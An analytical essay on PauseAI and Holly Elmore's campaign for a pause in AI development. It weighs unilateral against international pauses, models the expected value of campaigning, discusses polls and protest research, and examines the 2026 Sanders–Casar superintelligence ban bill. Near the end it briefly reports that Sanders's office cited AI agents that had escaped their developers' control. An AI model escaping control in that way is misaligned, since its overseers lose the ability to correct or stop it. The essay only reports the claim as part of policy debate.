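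Her other reason would hold even if China never paused. She asks why, if your neighbour is working on a bomb that could blow up in his face, you would start building one that could blow up in yours. If the United States paused and China destroyed the world a year later, she says, nobody watching it happen would think China had won, and everyone would have had another year to live.

The diplomatic argument has a weakness. If China wants a treaty because it is behind, the most valuable thing the United States can offer is to stop, and it can't offer that if it has already stopped. A conditional promise avoids this problem because nobody has to stop alone. Alexander quotes David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at recent protests for a pause. In Krueger's sequence, company leaders first agree to pause if others do, then the United States and China make the same conditional agreement, and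 an international pause follows.

The bomb analogy depends on a premise that Elmore does not defend at length, which is that a powerful AI is about as dangerous whoever builds it. Let r be the chance of disaster if the United States keeps racing, s the chance of disaster if China builds such a system after the United States has stopped, and q the chance that China gets that far. Stopping alone is then safer when

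q × s < r

If r and s are equal, this is true whenever there is any chance that China fails to build the system, and even if China is certain to build it, stopping buys time. But suppose that r is 20% and s is 40%. Stopping alone is now safer only if China has less than an even chance of getting there. (These numbers are just an illustration.)

People who think the builder matters may make s larger than r for two reasons. They may expect American companies to be more careful. They may also count a disaster that the analogy leaves out, which is a bomb that works. If China built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the Communist Party might be able to dominate every other country. Amodei has this in mind when he writes that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He runs a company that profits from building it, but the worry is widespread,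 and Elmore's interviewer at the Future of Life Institute put a version of it to her. She answered that justifications like this are how the world got into its present position. That may be true of the companies' behaviour and still not answer the argument.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, has a stronger objection because it does not require much faith in American companies. He argues that if the United States stops without an agreement that will hold, its rivals will catch up. When AI becomes truly dangerous, neither side will then have enough of a lead to spend a few months on safety or pause when it matters most. Shulman compares a solo pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once. He supports smaller reductions as a gesture of good faith if they leave a deterrent, but thinks that giving up the lead in AI would sacrifice far more. In remarks that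 another user quotes in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a forum thread that Elmore began in 2022, he says a pause would be "much more impactful later on", and that a voluntary one now might use up the chance for a later one. He might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

Elmore has replied that a pause by the leader would slow the followers too, because they copy its research. Shulman partly agrees but still expects the gap to close. He also thinks the slowdown would mostly come early, when it matters less. His reply seems right for a short pause that ends in a renewed race. It is weaker if the pause leads to a treaty before the lead runs out, so the length of the lead matters a lot.

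### Does PauseAI want countries to pause alone?

PauseAI wrote in its October 2024 proposal that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States or even just California. It also argued that nobody can expect a country to hold back for long while others continue, so the pause must be global. Its February 2025 proposal keeps both statements. In its theory of change, PauseAI does not expect any single country to pause.

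These positions are reasonably consistent. A group can say that a country ought to do something, predict that it won't, and ask for a treaty that would make doing it easier. A short national pause could also be a first step towards that treaty.

PauseAI's statements about a pause by one country are hard to reconcile. On its feasibility page, it says that a ban in the United States alone would pause the development of cutting-edge models. It adds that China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind", so "we shouldn't worry if their accession to a treaty happens somewhat later". But on its page about how a pause might go wrong, it says that a national pause could let worse actors get to AGI first, and might be worse than no pause at all. Both can be true only if the American lead lasts longer than it takes to bring the other countries into a treaty.

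The American lead was probably not that long even when PauseAI published its proposal in October 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released less than three months later, was already past the GPT-4 level at which PauseAI wanted to stop. An American ban that autumn would have left a Chinese company free to pass the limit before the end of the year. In late 2026, China is still years behind in making chips, but its best models trail American ones by only months, and PauseAI itself warns that treaties normally take years. An American ban would probably still slow the frontier down, since American companies have most of the compute and their rivals learn from them. But it would not stop the frontier from advancing, and PauseAI should drop the claim that it would.

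Elmore tried to settle the question in her forum thread in June 2025. She wrote that Shulman had objected only to countries pausing alone. She still "kind of" disagreed with him about that, but said that PauseAI does not campaign for such pauses. This is a fair description of the main campaign, and Alexander similarly writes of the whole movement that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". But Elmore's claim is hard to reconcile with a proposal that, four months earlier, still called for individual countries to act right now.

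One of Alexander's readers asked what the campaigners would want if China refused, and suspected that most of them would rather pause anyway. Elmore has said that she would. PauseAI's call for countries to act immediately suggests that it agrees with her, but its warning about worse actors suggests otherwise.

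## Why campaign for a pause that would be imperfectly obeyed?

Elmore has never made her campaign depend on getting exactly the treaty she asks for. She gave her reasons for campaigning in September 2023, in the online debate where Belrose argued against a pause. Several of those reasons would hold even if governments never signed anything.

### Benefits without a treaty

Some of the benefits Elmore hoped for require a ban that works nearly everywhere. Only such a ban would stop AI's harms, which range from lost jobs to extinction, from getting worse and give safety researchers a long time to work. A rogue actor who kept developing frontier AI could undo both benefits.

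Other benefits depend only on the public taking the danger seriously. Elmore's broad aim was to move the burden of proof onto the companies. She also expected that demanding a complete stop would make licences and monitoring look moderate. Politicians who wanted to restrain the industry would have voters' support when its lobbyists pressed them, and companies might adopt stronger safety measures to protect their image.

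She also counted delay itself as a benefit. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to finish the environmental assessments that some construction projects need, and she thought a similar delay of a few years in AI would be extremely valuable. The objection about rogue actors applies most strongly to this benefit. One reader replied that slow licensing would almost guarantee that the first superintelligence came from somebody who had never applied for a licence. China's best models are only months behind, so a three-year delay that bound only American companies could easily erase their lead.

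Putting the burden of proof on developers has a similar limit, since a US regulator can't require a company in Shenzhen to prove its systems safe. But most of the leading developers are American, so the requirement would at least reduce the danger from the companies closest to building dangerous systems.

PauseAI similarly expects that informing people about the risks will bring more money and jobs into AI safety and lead some people not to invest in or work on frontier projects. It protests outside AI companies partly because a bad reputation affects customers, investors and recruitment. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who supports a pause, thinks this stigma could work faster than regulation. However, stigma would work best on companies that protesters and journalists can reach.

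Elmore cited history as evidence that campaigns succeed. She credited the National Woman's Party with pressing Woodrow Wilson and the legislatures to give American women the vote, and the temperance movement with winning a national ban on alcohol, though she admitted it is hard to prove what causes social change. Prohibition is an awkward example here because so many people broke the law that bootleggers made fortunes, and the country repealed it after 13 years.

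### Who writes the rules?

Critics complained that "pause AI" was too vague to be a policy. Elmore answered that campaigners should say what a law is for and show that the public wants it, while legislators work out the details through debate and compromise. She also distrusted complicated demands, because each extra condition gives somebody a chance to get it wrong. She thought a demand to stop was hard to misread in a harmful way.

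Elmore campaigned for a full pause, but in early 2024 she told The Inside View that she would be very happy with "a compromise measure that just slows things down". She had a private ranking of such compromises but seldom discussed it, because listeners then mistook the compromise for her demand. She thought the best way to get any of them was to keep asking for a full pause.

Her example was a system in which every owner of AI hardware needed a licence and the authorities could stop its use if development became dangerous. That would be a useful compromise even against rogue actors, because it would create some of the means to find and stop them. Extra paperwork for American companies would also slow development, but it would do nothing about anyone else. So slowing development isn't enough to make a measure a good compromise.

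### Does decision theory say to try anyway?

PauseAI ends its page on feasibility by appealing to decision theory. It argues that even people who think a pause is quite unlikely should join, unless they doubt the biggest risks or have a better strategy. PauseAI gives no calculation, but the argument is presumably about expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

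Suppose a campaign with a budget as small as PauseAI's has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a working treaty, and the treaty would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points. On average, the campaign cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 80,000 of the eight billion people alive. If these invented numbers are roughly right, the campaign is well worth its budget even though it will almost certainly fail.

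But a campaign can also half succeed. Let p be the chance that it produces a working treaty, which lowers the risk by G. Let b be the chance that it produces a leaky or purely national pause, which raises the risk by H. Finally, let m be the chance that it produces milder rules that lower the risk by S. Leaving aside the cost, campaigning is worthwhile if

p × G + m × S > b × H

| Result of the campaign | Chance | Change in risk if it happens | Average change in risk |
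|---|---|---|---|
| Working treaty | 1 in 10,000 | −10 points | −0.001 points |
| Leaky or national pause | 1 in 1,000 | +2 points | +0.002 points |
| Useful milder rules | 1 in 500 | −1 point | −0.002 points |

If only the first two results are possible, the campaign causes a net loss of 80,000 lives on average. A leaky pause is easier to get than one that everyone obeys, and with these values of G and H, it needs to be only five times as likely to cancel the benefit of the treaty. The campaign becomes worthwhile again when the milder rules are included as a possible result. The whole case for it may therefore depend on the other benefits Elmore cites.

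Saying that the chances are small doesn't help, because if the campaign had a tenth of the influence, all three chances would shrink together and the comparison between them wouldn't change. PauseAI's appeal is a good reply to people who think campaigning is futile, but it doesn't answer those who think it could backfire.

Elmore can avoid the problem more easily than PauseAI can, because she thinks America should stop even if China doesn't. If she is right that this would be safer than racing, a national pause would be a benefit of campaigning rather than a risk. PauseAI says such a pause might be worse than none.

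### Getting the wrong pause

PauseAI expects its lobbying to have "vaguely directional effects, rather than precise effects", so it could end up with the kind of pause it warns about, either national or badly enforced. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, similarly guesses that a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn, with spotty enforcement and no effect on chips or training methods.

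PauseAI's remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants. That takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a weak safeguard. If legislators write the rules, as Elmore expects, they will tend to drop whatever is hardest to pass, and a treaty with inspections is much harder to get than a domestic ban. A two-word slogan also leaves out the most important condition, that everyone has to stop, and PauseAI has not been consistent about that condition.

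It would help more if PauseAI said in advance which compromises it would oppose. It could promise to campaign against any American ban that made no serious provision for other countries, or ask for a ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching one. This might lose it some allies, and its message would be harder to state briefly.

Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people worry too much about getting the rules exactly right. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will very often just slow development by accident. This is a fair answer to someone worried about losing the benefits of AI, but it is less reassuring about rogue actors, because a rule that slows only the developers who obey it may help those who don't.

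### Pressure to look safe

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different problem in the 2023 debate. He argued that public pressure would reward companies for looking safe rather than being safe. The best safety research is technical and hard to explain, so a company trying to please the public would probably work on something else. At the extreme, it might replace its safety team with compliance and publicity staff who did the minimum.

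Shah thought governments would respond to the same pressure. For example, if the public turned against the common method of training models to give answers that people rate highly, lawmakers might restrict it so heavily that companies switched to letting AI systems improve themselves. He expected that to be much worse.

He favoured a pause that would start when a model showed dangerous abilities in tests, and he approved of lobbying companies and officials directly. He also granted that public pressure would get more done, which he called a huge advantage. But he believed the best safety research happened inside the leading companies, so the risk of distorting it was decisive for him.

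Shah also disliked protests at the most careful companies, because they could put those companies at a disadvantage, and he was glad when Elmore held one at Meta. That protest drew 25 people and more press interest than she could easily handle. A later one, aimed at the British AI safety summit, got less attention. Elmore told The Inside View that she chose OpenAI for her next protest partly because people find a complaint against a company easier to understand than advice to governments. Press interest may therefore lead campaigners to target companies, although only governments can agree the treaty the campaigners want.

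An interviewer at the Future of Life Institute raised the objection about looking safe with Elmore in early 2024. Elmore had heard that when AI companies made safety commitments to the White House, their safety staff spent much of their time checking compliance instead of doing research. She called this "a very temporary problem", since such rich companies could hire compliance officers. If a company made its safety researchers do the paperwork permanently, she said, it couldn't have valued their research much. She also doubted that they would otherwise have been left to do research, because the company might have moved them to publicity or to making models more capable. A legal requirement at least stays in place when a company wants to drop it.

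This is a reasonable answer about staff time, but her only response to Shah's worry that the requirements themselves might be wrong is that she trusts companies no more than regulators.

Some later evidence supports Shah's account of the incentives, though it mostly concerns promises that companies made voluntarily. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to back them up. A politician's press release is weaker evidence than an audit. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the journalist Tom McKay (2026) judged in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that none of Amodei's three steps would slow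 things much on its own. Shah feared gestures like these, but they are also why Elmore wants laws rather than voluntary promises.

### Is the public on their side?

Elmore relied heavily on polls in 2023. That August, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. In the week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov had found 58% to 61% support for a pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question and found 51% support. PauseAI cites polls in which almost 70% support a pause and more than 60% support an international treaty to ban AGI.

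These numbers probably overstate how much people would do about it. In one survey, nearly half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, but a replication found support close to 15%. People can agree with a pollster's suggestion without letting it affect their vote.

American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in the countries that might not comply. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Elmore points out that the survey asked about today's products rather than future danger, and that she would agree with the statement herself. But campaigners can organise freely in America and not in China, so they are likely to have more success in America, and may win a ban there long before they can win the treaty that would make it safe.

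Research on protest partly supports Elmore's hope that an uncompromising group will make moderate ones more acceptable, as she thinks the animal rights group PETA did for quieter vegetarians like her. In experiments published in 2022, the sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues found that a radical group could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, not radical aims. PauseAI and Elmore combine a drastic aim with polite, legal protest, so the finding may not apply to them. An earlier experiment by Simpson's team found that violence makes protesters look unreasonable and reduces support for them, which is a good reason not to adopt radical tactics.

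The campaign's record is hard to judge. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that media coverage was her main route to influence, and that nobody can be sure what a protest achieves. PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping people in charge of AI, alongside teachers' and actors' unions and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Elmore had wanted a broad coalition like this one to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

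Some politicians have moved towards the campaigners' position. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports that the Michigan politician Abdul El-Sayed supports a pause. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

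PauseAI probably doesn't deserve most of the credit. Sanders's office explained his bill by pointing to AI agents that had escaped their developers' control and to executives' own admissions, and didn't mention protests. Local resistance to data centres has had other causes too. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes temporary bans in towns and counties across several states, and a campaign for a national moratorium by more than 200 groups worried about electricity bills and the climate. But Elmore argued that a movement can only make use of a frightening event if it is already organised when the event happens.

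### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

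Neither that summary nor the announcement from Sanders's office names any campaign group as a supporter, so it is unclear whether PauseAI or PauseAI US endorsed the bill. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. He gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress.

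The bill relies mostly on diplomacy to restrain foreign developers. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the domestic pause would begin without any of this and end when the American rules were ready, whether or not China had stopped. That makes it very similar to the national pause that PauseAI warns about.

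According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an agreement abroad. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not apply to Chinese ones.

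The ban would also cover less advanced systems than its title suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that it covers any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can already do this. Americans could not legally develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, while a laboratory in China could keep training one.

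Reactions to the bill partly fit Elmore's prediction that a drastic demand makes other proposals look moderate. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". The bill also risks making AI safety a partisan issue, which Elmore considered the biggest drawback of campaigning. Both sponsors are leading progressives, while Donald Trump has dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and says whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins.

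Casar is now considering a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and thinks it might attract Republicans. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI now helps with the research. A narrow ban would take that speedup away from American companies, but their Chinese rivals could keep it unless there were an international agreement.
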